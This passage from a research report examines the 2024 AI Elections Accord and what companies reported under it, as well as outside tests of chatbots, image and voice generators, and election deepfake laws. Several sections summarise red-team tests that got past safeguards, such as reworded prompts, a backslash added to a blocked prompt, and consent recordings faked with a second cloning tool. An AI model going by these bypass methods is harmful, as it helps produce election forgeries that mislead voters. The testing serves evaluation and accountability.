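But so many companies probably signed the accord because it required so little of them. O'Brien and Swenson thought its vagueness had helped win over a wide range of companies, including X, whose owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its moderation teams. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the looseness, saying that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that nobody was trying to "impose a straitjacket".

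On the day the accord launched, Lisa Gilbert of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen said in *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* (2024) that a promise to "self-police will help, but it's not enough". The group wanted companies to hold back risky tools, especially video generators, until they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI kept its video model Sora from the general public until December, after the American election, but the accord did not require the delay.

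The Brennan Center objected that nobody could tell whether the companies were keeping their word. About half of the original signatories had made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and the public still had no good way to judge the results. The Center asked each company to report monthly on matters such as how many staff worked on the problem, which languages its moderators spoke and how much AI content it had removed. It also questioned what the accord could mean for Stability AI and Meta, which released models for download.

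In CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024), a confident Dave Leichtman of Microsoft told a reporter, "The proof is in the pudding, right?" He said he hoped the Brennan Center would agree once the election was over.

### What the companies reported

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was the first official to press the signatories for details. He wrote to 26 of them on 14 May 2024 (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2024). The accord gave him no power to require an answer. Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024) reports that he told them the accord's impact would depend on the "efficacy – and durability" of what they did.

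Senator Mark Warner published the replies on 7 August, less than a hundred days before the American election. Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota had not replied. In his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), Warner acknowledged that many companies had clear policies and tested their models before release. But he found a "very concerning lack of specificity" about how they enforced those policies, and few of them gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it. He was also worried that the companies had no robust, standard way of sharing information about deceptive content, the subject of the fifth step.

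In September, signatories posted their own accounts in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024). Several describe real work:

- ElevenLabs had released a tool that lets anyone check whether its software made a recording. It blocked clones of major candidates' voices and could trace a clip back to the account that made it.
- OpenAI had begun attaching signed metadata to every image from its DALL·E 3 generator, using the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. It also trained its systems to refuse requests for images of real people.
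- Google restricted the election questions its AI products would answer, and required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content.
- TikTok had started reading C2PA metadata so that it could label AI images and videos made elsewhere.
- Microsoft had opened a portal where candidates and election authorities could report deepfakes of themselves.

Other entries had little to do with the accord. LG AI Research presented a chatbot for employees of the LG Group as evidence of progress, although the accord exempts tools made mainly for business use. Nota, which sells AI software to newsrooms, mostly reported that it had signed up dozens of television stations, newspapers and magazines.

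It is also hard to know how much of what the companies did was because of the accord. Meta's rule that political advertisers must disclose AI content dates from January 2024, and TikTok had offered creators a labelling tool since 2023. OpenAI set out its election plans on 15 January, a month before the accord was signed in Munich, and updated the post after the American vote (OpenAI, 2024). The accord may have kept the companies working on these measures, but their own reports can't show that it did.

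The most concrete figures came after the election, when the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for an update. Amazon's published reply, from Schrantz (2025), describes watermarks and safety testing but does not mention elections. OpenAI reported that in the month before the vote, ChatGPT refused an estimated 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J. D. Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz, and about a million of its answers directed people to CanIVote.org, a voting information site run by state election officials. On election day and the day after, around two million answers told people who asked for results to check news organisations.

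These figures show that OpenAI's safeguards were running at large scale, but not how many requests for fake images got through or how many voters followed the link.

Microsoft's reports illustrate why agreed measures matter. In September it reported more than 150 training sessions on deceptive AI for political groups, with over 4,700 participants, but in January it reported "hundreds of trainings" with over three thousand participants. The later figure may cover a narrower group, but Microsoft did not explain the difference, and the accord made no one responsible for asking. Its American awareness campaign produced more than 30 million impressions and about 20,000 visits to official election websites, or roughly one visit per 1,500 impressions.

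### How the Brennan Center rated them

A year after the launch, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed what the signatories had reported in their replies to Warner, their September updates and their answers to the Center's own request of December 2024. For each of these sources, the Center rated each company's eight commitments as met, partly met, or not met because the company had reported nothing or shown no progress. It marked a commitment as not applicable where a company's products made it irrelevant. For example, Arm designs processors and did not need a policy on deepfakes.

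According to the method appendix of *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center assumed good faith and did not use outside information to verify any claim. It judged a commitment more strictly where the accord's wording was firm and more leniently where the examples followed a phrase such as "this might include".

Even on those terms, reporting was patchy. Some 85% of the signatories gave Warner some information, which fits 22 of the 26 he wrote to if GitHub and LinkedIn count as having replied through their parent, Microsoft. The Center found that fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website, although the page has statements from 14 of the 27. Twelve answered the Center. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft,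 OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

The company evaluations that the Brennan Center (2025) published with its assessment vary widely. The table counts each company's best rating on each of the eight commitments, so a weak reply does not lower a company's score if it gave a better one on the same commitment.

| Company | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 0 | 0 |
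| ElevenLabs | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Adobe | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| IBM | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Inflection AI | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GitHub | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Intuit | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A low score often means that a company did not report, not that it did nothing. Missing reports accounted for 65.5% of "not met" ratings, and the rest went to companies that submitted a report but left out the commitment. Anthropic told Warner about seven of the eight steps but left out public education, which was therefore rated "not met". It also scored only "partly met" on technology, which covers marking AI images, audio and video. Anthropic's models do not produce these, so "not applicable" might have been a fairer rating for much of that step.

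A high score depends on how well the company described its work. Google's September update described its support for media literacy only in general terms, and the Center rated public education "partly met". Google's letter to Warner had listed election information panels, €25 million for media literacy programmes and support for a fact-checking fund, and that earned "met" for the same commitment in the same year. The ratings work best as a measure of disclosure, which was one of the eight commitments.

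Some replies contained almost nothing to rate. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but did not explain what those teams did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group as evidence that it was helping other companies, but did not describe contributing anything to the group's work.

A handful of companies, Google above all, showed that they had done much of what the accord describes. Most did not show this, and outsiders could not verify any company's claims. The Center blamed the accord's design, which gave civil society groups no role and no chance to audit compliance. For any future accord, it recommended detailed reporting rules and independent audits. Signatories would pay for the audits through a common fund, and a board of academics and civil society experts would supervise the auditors.

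Leichtman's test of looking back after the election therefore could not show whether the companies had kept their promises. The Center noted that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but that may be because forgers were few or clumsy, or because voters were hard to fool.

### After the accord ran out

The companies do not appear to have renewed the accord. The Munich Security Conference, which had taken on coordinating the signatories, brought some of them together with political leaders in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. In February 2025 it held a roundtable in Munich on the accord and the future of AI and elections, with 25 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society. Just Security (2025) had urged leaders to use that year's conference to improve the text, but the conference's page on the accord mentions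 no successor. Germany held a national election on 23 February, eight weeks after the commitments had lapsed.

Since then, each provider has written its own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published plans for the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Two of these plans refer to 2024, and none discusses an election held in 2025.

All three companies use voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works, and OpenAI and Google also show live results from the Associated Press. OpenAI now adds SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to the images its tools generate, in addition to C2PA metadata. In 2024, the Brennan Center hoped Google would share SynthID with the other signatories. Sharing it with OpenAI took more than two years and happened through a partnership between companies, not through the accord.

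The rules on campaigning, however, have loosened. Anthropic said in a September 2024 update that it prohibited using its products for "political lobbying or campaigning". Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published on 24 April, instead bans deceptive campaigns, and the company's tests now treat a request to create campaign content as legitimate. OpenAI said publicly in 2024 that it prohibited political campaigning with its tools. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits only "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and allows campaigns to use its products for planning, translation and everyday writing. Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) notes that OpenAI's formal policy still banned any use for political campaigning.

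In 2024, Google restricted which election questions its AI products would answer. By September 2026, the Gemini app was giving users polling places and registration deadlines, according to *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). Google still required political advertisers to disclose synthetic content, and it promised new limits on misleading election images but did not describe them.

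These changes are defensible, since a local candidate who translates a leaflet with a chatbot harms nobody, and a voter is better off with an official polling address than with a refusal. But each company made its changes alone and could reverse them the same way, so a campaign may get help from one provider with work that another forbids. When the Election Commission of India changes its code by letter, the change at least applies to every party at once.

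OpenAI adopted something close to an election-period rule. It does not accept political advertisements "this cycle". In an update on 20 October, two weeks before the vote, it announced that requests for pictures that show election interference or might discourage voting would now produce cartoon-like drawings instead of realistic images. The statement does not repeat the 2024 promise to refuse images of real people.

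Anthropic published more test results than the others. It gave its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time. In simulated conversations with someone running a covert influence operation, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. Anthropic also tested whether its models could run such an operation on their own. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half with safeguards off. These results are more informative than what most signatories reported in 2024, but Anthropic designed the tests, and the other companies did not run the same ones.

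Senator Mark Warner tried again on 16 March 2026, sending letters to seventeen recipients (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). Eight of them had not signed the 2024 accord, including Midjourney, Canva, Reddit and xAI. He called the accord and similar voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but counted them, along with state laws, among the only meaningful protections before the midterms (Warner, 2026).

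His requests addressed several of the accord's gaps. He asked for prominent visible watermarks, a way for victims of impersonation to report fakes, and a public database of manipulated content that broke platforms' rules. He also asked providers to require companies that resell their tools to mark content in the same way, which would cover some of the business use that the accord exempted. The requests had no deadline and no penalty. In June, civil society groups also appealed to technology executives in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026).

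The companies' plans were uneven when Bernard compared them on 10 June. Microsoft had not updated the election commitments it made before 2024. Meta's statement covered labels, advertising and influence campaigns, but not safeguards for its own AI models. xAI, Musk's AI company, had no clear election policy, and its chatbot would endorse candidates, according to a San Francisco Standard report that Bernard cites.

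## How did AI products behave during the 2024 campaigns, and did the promises make a difference?

The companies' own reports could not show whether they had kept their promises, so the best evidence comes from outsiders who tried the products. Throughout 2024, journalists, campaign groups and academics asked chatbots how to vote and asked image and voice generators for fakes of politicians. Most of these tests were small, and the companies have since replaced the versions tested, so the results are not a guide to the tools that voters and campaigners use now.

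### What chatbots told voters

On 25 January 2024, three weeks before the companies announced the accord, more than 40 election officials, AI experts and journalists met in New York to test five AI models. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, organised the test. Small teams put 26 questions that a voter might ask to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, and voted on whether each of the 130 answers was inaccurate, harmful, incomplete or biased. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, team majorities rated 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, for example because they could keep someone from voting.

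GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers rated inaccurate. Claude got nearly half wrong, and the other three more than 60%. All five failed a question about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, which bans campaign clothing at the polls. Nevada lets people register on election day, but four of the models answered that registration closed weeks earlier. Gemini replied that no voting precinct existed for a zip code in a mostly Black part of Philadelphia. All five satisfied every rater on only one question, which was about claims that the 2020 election had been stolen. The companies had probably prepared their models for questions about that controversy, but not for ordinary questions about local procedure.

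Four of the five companies replied:

- Meta called the results "meaningless" because the testers had used the interface for software developers. It said that Meta AI, its consumer chatbot, sent users to official sources for most of the same questions.
- Google also said that its developer interface might perform differently from its chatbot, and that it had updated Gemini since the test.
- Anthropic pointed to a pop-up, announced after the test, that would send American users with election questions to a non-partisan voting site. It would not appear for developers.
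- OpenAI said it would keep improving its safeguards.

Mistral did not respond.

Meta's objection is fair if the question is what users of the main chatbots saw. Ten days before the test, OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would direct people to CanIVote.org. None of the GPT-4 answers mentioned the site, but the promise concerned ChatGPT, not the developer interface. However, voters also use these models through other companies' apps, which may lack the safeguards on the maker's own chatbot. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes other weaknesses in the test. The sample was small and not representative, and the raters could see which model had written each answer.

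The most serious chatbot error of the American campaign came from Grok, the chatbot on X, which the testers had not included. Within hours of President Biden's withdrawal from the race on 21 July 2024, Grok was telling users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, which implied that the Democrats could not replace him there. This was false in all nine. Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it carried a disclaimer, but people shared its answer in posts that reached millions. Grok repeated the claim until X corrected it on 31 July.

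On 5 August, the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Elon Musk, X's owner, asking that X direct election questions to CanIVote.org, as OpenAI had agreed to do (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Later that month X made a similar change to Grok, which began its answers to such questions by pointing users to Vote.gov, the federal government's voting site (Fortune, 2024).

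X had signed the accord, but the accord did not cover text, so the false deadlines did not violate it. The officials had no power to order a correction. Public embarrassment led X to correct the error, which is how a voluntary party code is supposed to work, but the correction took ten days. If the error had appeared in the last week of October, the correction would have come after the vote.

Researchers have continued to test chatbots since 2024. The AI Democracy Projects' second report found that models also did poorly on election questions in Spanish. Voters also ask chatbots whom to vote for, and in October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority tested the advice chatbots give. It gave four chatbots, including ChatGPT, the political views of made-up voters and compared their advice with that of established Dutch voting guides. In 56% of cases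 the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, though fifteen parties held seats in parliament at the time. The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice.

After the 2024 American election, OpenAI reported that it had worked to keep ChatGPT from recommending candidates, even when users asked. The Dutch result suggests that this safeguard did not extend to advice on which party to vote for in another country a year later.

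American studies of the 2026 elections are closer to what voters see, because they test consumer products. *AI and Elections*, from the pro-democracy group States United, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions in two rounds, in late 2025 and early 2026, and checked whether the answers sent people to their state's official election website. More people now depend on those answers. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots and 60% read AI summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation. ISD's earlier research found that hostile actors can influence chatbots on topics where reliable information is scarce. Local voting rules, which can differ from county to county, are an obvious target.

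### Fake pictures of candidates and ballot boxes

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tested the image generators Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio in February 2024. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts. Half asked for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, such as Trump in a jail cell, and half asked for evidence of fraud or intimidation at the polls. If a plain request did not work, they tried up to five reworded versions, for instance describing a candidate without naming him. A tool failed the test if it produced an image that at least two of three researchers found realistic and misleading.

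The four AI image tools failed in 41% of the 160 test runs and in 59% of those with voting prompts, although all four companies banned misleading content and three had specific rules on elections. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every picture of a candidate but produced misleading images in 55% and 75% of voting runs, respectively. DreamStudio rarely refused a prompt and scored fairly well only because many of its pictures had visible errors, a protection that disappeared as the software improved.

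Midjourney, the only one of the four whose maker had not signed the accord, did worst. In March it announced that it would block pictures of Biden and Trump. The Center for Countering Digital Hate then tested Midjourney and ChatGPT again, this time with prompts about six American and European leaders. *AI election misinformation* (2024), which the Center published on 5 June, reports that Midjourney still produced misleading images in half of the tests on Biden and Trump. Adding a single backslash to a blocked prompt sometimes got around the ban. Midjourney did not respond to a request for comment, Dawn reported.

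The third test in the table came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, Brewster and Rubinson (2024) tried 20 prompts based on false news stories, only some of them about elections, on three image generators. They ran the test in August 2024, six days after X released Grok's generator, which was one of the three.

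| Share of tests that produced a misleading image | OpenAI (ChatGPT or DALL·E) | Midjourney | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, February 2024, all 40 prompts | 28% | 65% | Image Creator 38%, DreamStudio 35% |
| Same test, 20 candidate prompts only | 0% | 65% | Image Creator 0%, DreamStudio 30% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, June 2024, political leaders | 3.3% | 40% | not tested |
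| Brewster and Rubinson, August 2024, 20 prompts | 10% | 45% | Grok 80% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 28% to 3.3% after OpenAI signed the accord, but that drop doesn't show that ChatGPT improved. The June test had no prompts about ballots or polling places, where ChatGPT had failed in February, and its score on pictures of politicians was already zero. Midjourney had signed nothing, yet its score on Biden and Trump improved a little, from 65% to 50%. Its ban came shortly after the Center's first report, so publicity may have had more effect than the accord.

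Grok's score is awkward for the accord because X signed it, though xAI, Musk's company that develops Grok, did not. When NewsGuard asked X about the results, it got the automatic reply "Busy now, please check back later." OpenAI sent a document on its safeguards, and Midjourney did not immediately answer. Business Insider reported that in a separate test by the Center, Grok refused none of 60 election prompts, though it struggled to draw Kamala Harris convincingly.

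### A month of blocking at Stability AI

All of these tests were snapshots. The best evidence on how safeguards changed during the campaign comes from *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, by the Princeton researchers Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025). They turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 requests for photographs. Every week for 18 weeks, from 4 August to 30 November 2024, they sent the same 400 requests to OpenAI, Stability AI and a smaller company, StarryAI, for a total of 7,200 requests to each company.

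StarryAI, which had not signed the accord, blocked nothing. OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, usually between 15% and 20% a week, and rewrote the rest before its image model saw them. Every original request named a politician, but only 1% still did after rewriting. For example, a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for "a Caucasian male politician". OpenAI's blocking looked haphazard. When it blocked one version of a request, it blocked a reworded version only a quarter of the time. This inconsistency mattered less because the rewriting removed nearly all the politicians' names.

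Stability AI signed the accord in February, but its blocking rate stayed under 1% until late October. Two weeks before the vote, the rate jumped to about 64%, and it reached 96% for people on the presidential tickets. The blocking stopped two weeks after the vote. The researchers found no clear change in the company's published policy to explain these shifts.

Stability AI had in effect adopted a temporary election-period rule without telling anyone. An unannounced rule can't reassure a candidate or deter a forger, and this one started too late for the millions of Americans who had already voted. Such a rule also makes one-off tests unreliable. A tester would have found almost no safeguards at Stability AI in mid-October and strict ones a week or two later.

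Microsoft, a signatory, supported the Princeton study. The study took its requests from real headlines, many of them harmless, so a low blocking rate does not imply a high failure rate.

OpenAI reported refusing 250,000 requests for pictures of leading politicians in the month before the vote. Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation* reports that Meta's Imagine tool refused 590,000 in the same month. OpenAI's figure fits the outside tests, in which its tools almost never produced a recognisable candidate. But neither company published the total number of requests, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate. The figures also don't separate attempted forgeries from jokes meant for friends.

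### Cloned voices

The clearest difference between a signatory and its competitors was in voice cloning. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested six popular tools in May. Each tool was asked for five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians, such as Trump telling people not to vote because of a bomb threat. Of the 240 tests, 193 (80%) produced a convincing fake.

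| Tool | Convincing fakes out of 40 |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs (signed the accord) | 14 |
| Veed | 27 |
| Descript | 34 |
| Invideo AI | 38 |
| PlayHT | 40 |
| Speechify | 40 |

ElevenLabs, the only signatory among the six companies tested, produced convincing fakes in 35% of its tests, compared with about 90% for the other five together. It was also the only one that recognised and blocked politicians' voices. It blocked all 25 requests for the five American and British politicians, but 14 of the 15 requests for Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton produced convincing fakes, only weeks before the European Parliament elections. The accord was meant to cover elections everywhere, but ElevenLabs had blocked politicians' voices in only some of the places about to vote.

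Three of the other tools had a seemingly stronger safeguard: before cloning a voice, they required a recording of that person reading a set sentence, which a forger would not have. The researchers faked the recording with a different voice-cloning tool. One company's safeguard therefore depended on what its competitors allowed, which is the main practical argument for common rules. The Center drew this conclusion itself and called voluntary commitments "meaningless" without action. It is a campaign group that wanted regulation, but it published its method and counts, and its results do not depend on its politics.

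### The fakes that surfaced

The year's most notorious fake, a January robocall to New Hampshire voters in a clone of Biden's voice, came before most of these safeguards existed. A New Orleans street magician made the recording for a political consultant and said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar, according to PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and a phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also charged the consultant with 13 felonies, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

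The regulator issued the fines quickly because its existing robocall rules applied whether or not the voice was artificial. It fined the person who ordered the calls and the company that carried them. The companies that make voice-cloning software had no comparable regulator.

The robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it on that scale. Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined all 78 cases on WIRED's list of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reported that 39 involved no intent to deceive. Some were parodies. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters campaigned with AI, they seemed to want to improve their material rather than mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice spoke to voters using a clone of it, and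 told them it was a clone.

The two estimated that making each of the 39 deceptive fakes without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars, for a video editor or a voice actor. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut clips, were seven times as common as AI-made content in American election misinformation.

Other counts were also low. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 British general election. They found 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. In written evidence to Parliament, the Turing Institute said the fakes had little effect because there were few of them and their audiences mostly agreed with them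 already.

Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024 (Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024)). That figure is less conclusive than it sounds because it compares AI content on those topics with a total that appears to include misinformation on every subject, which would make the share smaller. It also leaves out anything the fact-checkers never saw, including private messages.

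### Three explanations for a quiet year

Few damaging fakes surfaced in 2024. The safeguards may have worked, the threat may have been smaller than people feared, or fakes may have spread without anyone counting them. Companies prefer the first explanation. Meta credited its existing policies and processes when it announced the 1% figure.

Safeguards alone can't explain the result, because they were easy to avoid. A forger blocked by ChatGPT could use Midjourney, Grok, Speechify or a model downloaded to a laptop. Safeguards on popular products may still have discouraged casual users. Greene and colleagues argue that these products matter most because ordinary users, not organised operations, post most misleading political content.

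Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people overestimated the threat. They say the hard part has always been getting people to see and believe a fake, not making one, and AI does little to help with that. Most people who believe a false story already wanted to, so a crude edit is good enough. This argument fits 2024 well, since good tools were freely available and few people used them to deceive on a large scale, but it is weaker as a forecast. In Assam in 2026, one anonymous account's AI-made posts drew 40 million views, so AI may matter more when somebody has already built an audience.

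Some fakes certainly went uncounted. Every list depends on a journalist or fact-checker noticing a fake and recognising it as AI-made, and a recording shared in private chat groups during a local race would probably be on none of them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may have gaps, and a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had 133 entries. But observers missed cheap fakes too, and they would have had to miss AI fakes far more often to overturn the ratio of seven to one.

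The 2024 evidence best fits the explanation that the threat was overestimated and safeguards played a minor part. To test this properly, researchers would need a random sample of political posts, including posts nobody had flagged, to estimate how many fakes were missing from the lists of known ones. They would also need to trace the known fakes to the tools that made them. If most came from tools with weak safeguards, stronger safeguards had at least forced forgers to use other tools. If AI fakes were rare across all tools, there was little demand for them.

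The tests give mixed evidence on whether the accord changed the companies' behaviour. Signatories did better than other companies in voice cloning, where ElevenLabs far outperformed its competitors, and partly in images, where OpenAI and Microsoft did better than Midjourney on pictures of candidates. But the signatories also included X, whose Grok did worst of all, and Stability AI, which blocked almost nothing for eight months after signing. A gap between the groups would not prove that the accord caused it, because companies that already had safeguards had the least to lose by signing.

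Comparing the same company before and after signing avoids that problem but creates another, since models and policies changed for many reasons in 2024. The two comparisons work best together. If signatories' failure rate fell from 40% to 20% over the year while other companies' fell from 60% to 50%, the other companies' 10-point fall would be an estimate of how much signatories' rate would have fallen without the accord. The accord might then explain the remaining 10 points.

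Nobody collected the data needed to tell whether the promises made a difference. That would have required running the same prompts on products from companies that signed the accord and companies that didn't, both before 16 February 2024 and during the campaigns. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested image tools twice but used different prompts each time. The Princeton researchers reused the same prompts but didn't start until August. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is for Stability AI. The Center found that the company's DreamStudio rarely refused a request in February, and its developer interface refused almost none from August until late October. Signing the accord seems to have made no difference at Stability AI until two weeks before the American vote.

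## Did laws that restrict election deepfakes for a fixed period work?

Stability AI chose its own date to start blocking pictures of politicians and told nobody. South Korea, Singapore and some American states have set the dates in law, so that candidates and people who make deepfakes can know when a deepfake becomes illegal.

| Place | Period | What the law bans | Who is liable | Heaviest penalty |
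|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 90 days before the vote | Realistic AI-made campaign material | Anyone who makes, edits or distributes it | Seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won |
| Singapore | Issue of the writ of election to the close of polling | Realistic fakes of what a candidate said or did | Anyone who publishes or shares them, and platforms that ignore a removal order | S$1 million for platforms, a year in jail for others |
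| Texas | 30 days before the vote | Deceptive fabricated videos meant to hurt a candidate or sway the result | Whoever makes and distributes them | A year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| Minnesota | 90 days before a vote or party convention, and once absentee voting starts | Realistic fakes of a person, made without consent and meant to hurt a candidate or sway the result | Anyone who knew or should have known that the item was fake | Criminal conviction, and loss of office for state and local candidates |

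### South Korea's 90 days

In South Korea's 2022 presidential campaign, the conservative People Power Party ran videos in which an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, gave cheeky answers to voters' questions. Young voters liked them. In the local elections that June, some of the party's candidates used the avatar to fake endorsements from Yoon, and the National Election Commission (NEC) could do little because the law set no punishment for this.

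Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee that began discussing the rule in November 2023 first leaned towards allowing AI material with a label. It moved to a blanket ban after Jang Dong-hyeok, who now leads the People Power Party, argued that "fake videos" were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. Members looked at California's 60-day limit, but they took the 90 days from a South Korean rule that stops legislators from publishing reports on their own work before a general election. The length of the ban was therefore not based on how long a fake keeps misleading people.

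The ban avoids Jang's definition problem because it does not depend on deception. A fan's flattering clip is as illegal as a forged confession if it looks real and is used to campaign for someone. Before the 90-day period, the same clip is legal if labeled.

South Korea's ban took effect in January 2024, according to *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, in which Singapore's digital minister surveyed foreign laws. The National Election Commission found 129 illegal deepfakes between 29 January and 16 February, according to The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). Later totals come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* and, for 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

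| Vote | Deepfake posts the NEC asked platforms to delete | Who was looking |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, parliament | 388 | A task force |
| June 2025, president | 10,510 | A special response team with a much larger workforce |
| June 2026, local | 10,319 by 27 May, a week before the vote | A 440-member team with detection software |

Deletion requests rose 27-fold between the first two votes. The Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election* reports that the NEC put many more people on the task before the 2025 vote, so some of the increase must come from more searching. For the 2026 vote, the NEC set up its team six months ahead and gave it Aegis, a detection program that South Korea's forensic service helped develop. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that they increasingly rely on the program because they often can't tell a fake by eye. Image and video generators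 also improved a great deal over those two years, so there were surely more fakes to find. Separating the two causes would require knowing how many posts the staff examined each time and what share of them broke the law, and a count of deletion requests doesn't include either figure.

Very few people faced more than a deleted post. By 20 May 2026, the NEC had made 8,832 deletion requests for that year's election but had taken only 35 formal steps, about one for every 250 requests: 32 warnings, two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation.

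The NEC made its first police complaint under the deepfake rules in February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. By then there had been two national elections and almost 11,000 deletion requests. The complaint was against Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of a district in Ulsan. He had posted a fake news report, with an AI-made anchor, claiming that TIME magazine had picked him as the person to lead the district. The NEC filed the complaint 114 days before the vote, so the ban wasn't yet in force, and Park withdrew two weeks later. The case was based on the report being false, so a rule against deception would have covered it at any time of year.

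The law did not obviously deter bigger campaigns. Five days before the June 2026 vote, the OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026) recorded allegations that the campaign of a candidate for governor of Gyeongnam had made deepfakes to defame an opponent. Police were investigating and suspected public officials of taking part.

Deletion requests do not always lead to deletion. The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports, using NEC data that an opposition legislator obtained, that staff detected 251,379 illegal online election posts of every kind over four elections. The 10,000 posts in the headline would be about 4% of that total. The NEC also struggles to see into closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Some of the posts it finds are harmless, and officials say people often ask why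 they interfere with posts made "out of fan support".

South Korea's ban has let officials quickly get public posts taken down, more than 200 a day in late May 2026. There is much less evidence that it discouraged people from making them.

### Singapore, from the writ to the close of polling

Singapore considered a wider ban like South Korea's and decided against it. Josephine Teo told Parliament that there was nothing inherently wrong with using AI in political content (*Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*). The law that Parliament passed on 15 October 2024, known as ELIONA, covers only online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. It applies however the content was manipulated, according to *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*, a summary by the digital ministry,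 MDDI. The Edge Singapore explains that a fake is illegal whether it helps or hurts the candidate. Sharing or boosting one is also an offence.

Mothership (2024), a Singaporean news site, sets out the procedure:

1. A candidate asks the Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, to review a post, and can sign a declaration that the depiction is false.
2. The Returning Officer can order the person who posted it, the platform or an internet provider to take it down or block it in Singapore.
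3. A platform that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else faces up to S$1,000 or a year in jail.

A candidate who lies in the declaration risks having their election result voided, according to Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication. That penalty addresses the obvious abuse of claiming that a genuine, embarrassing recording is fake.

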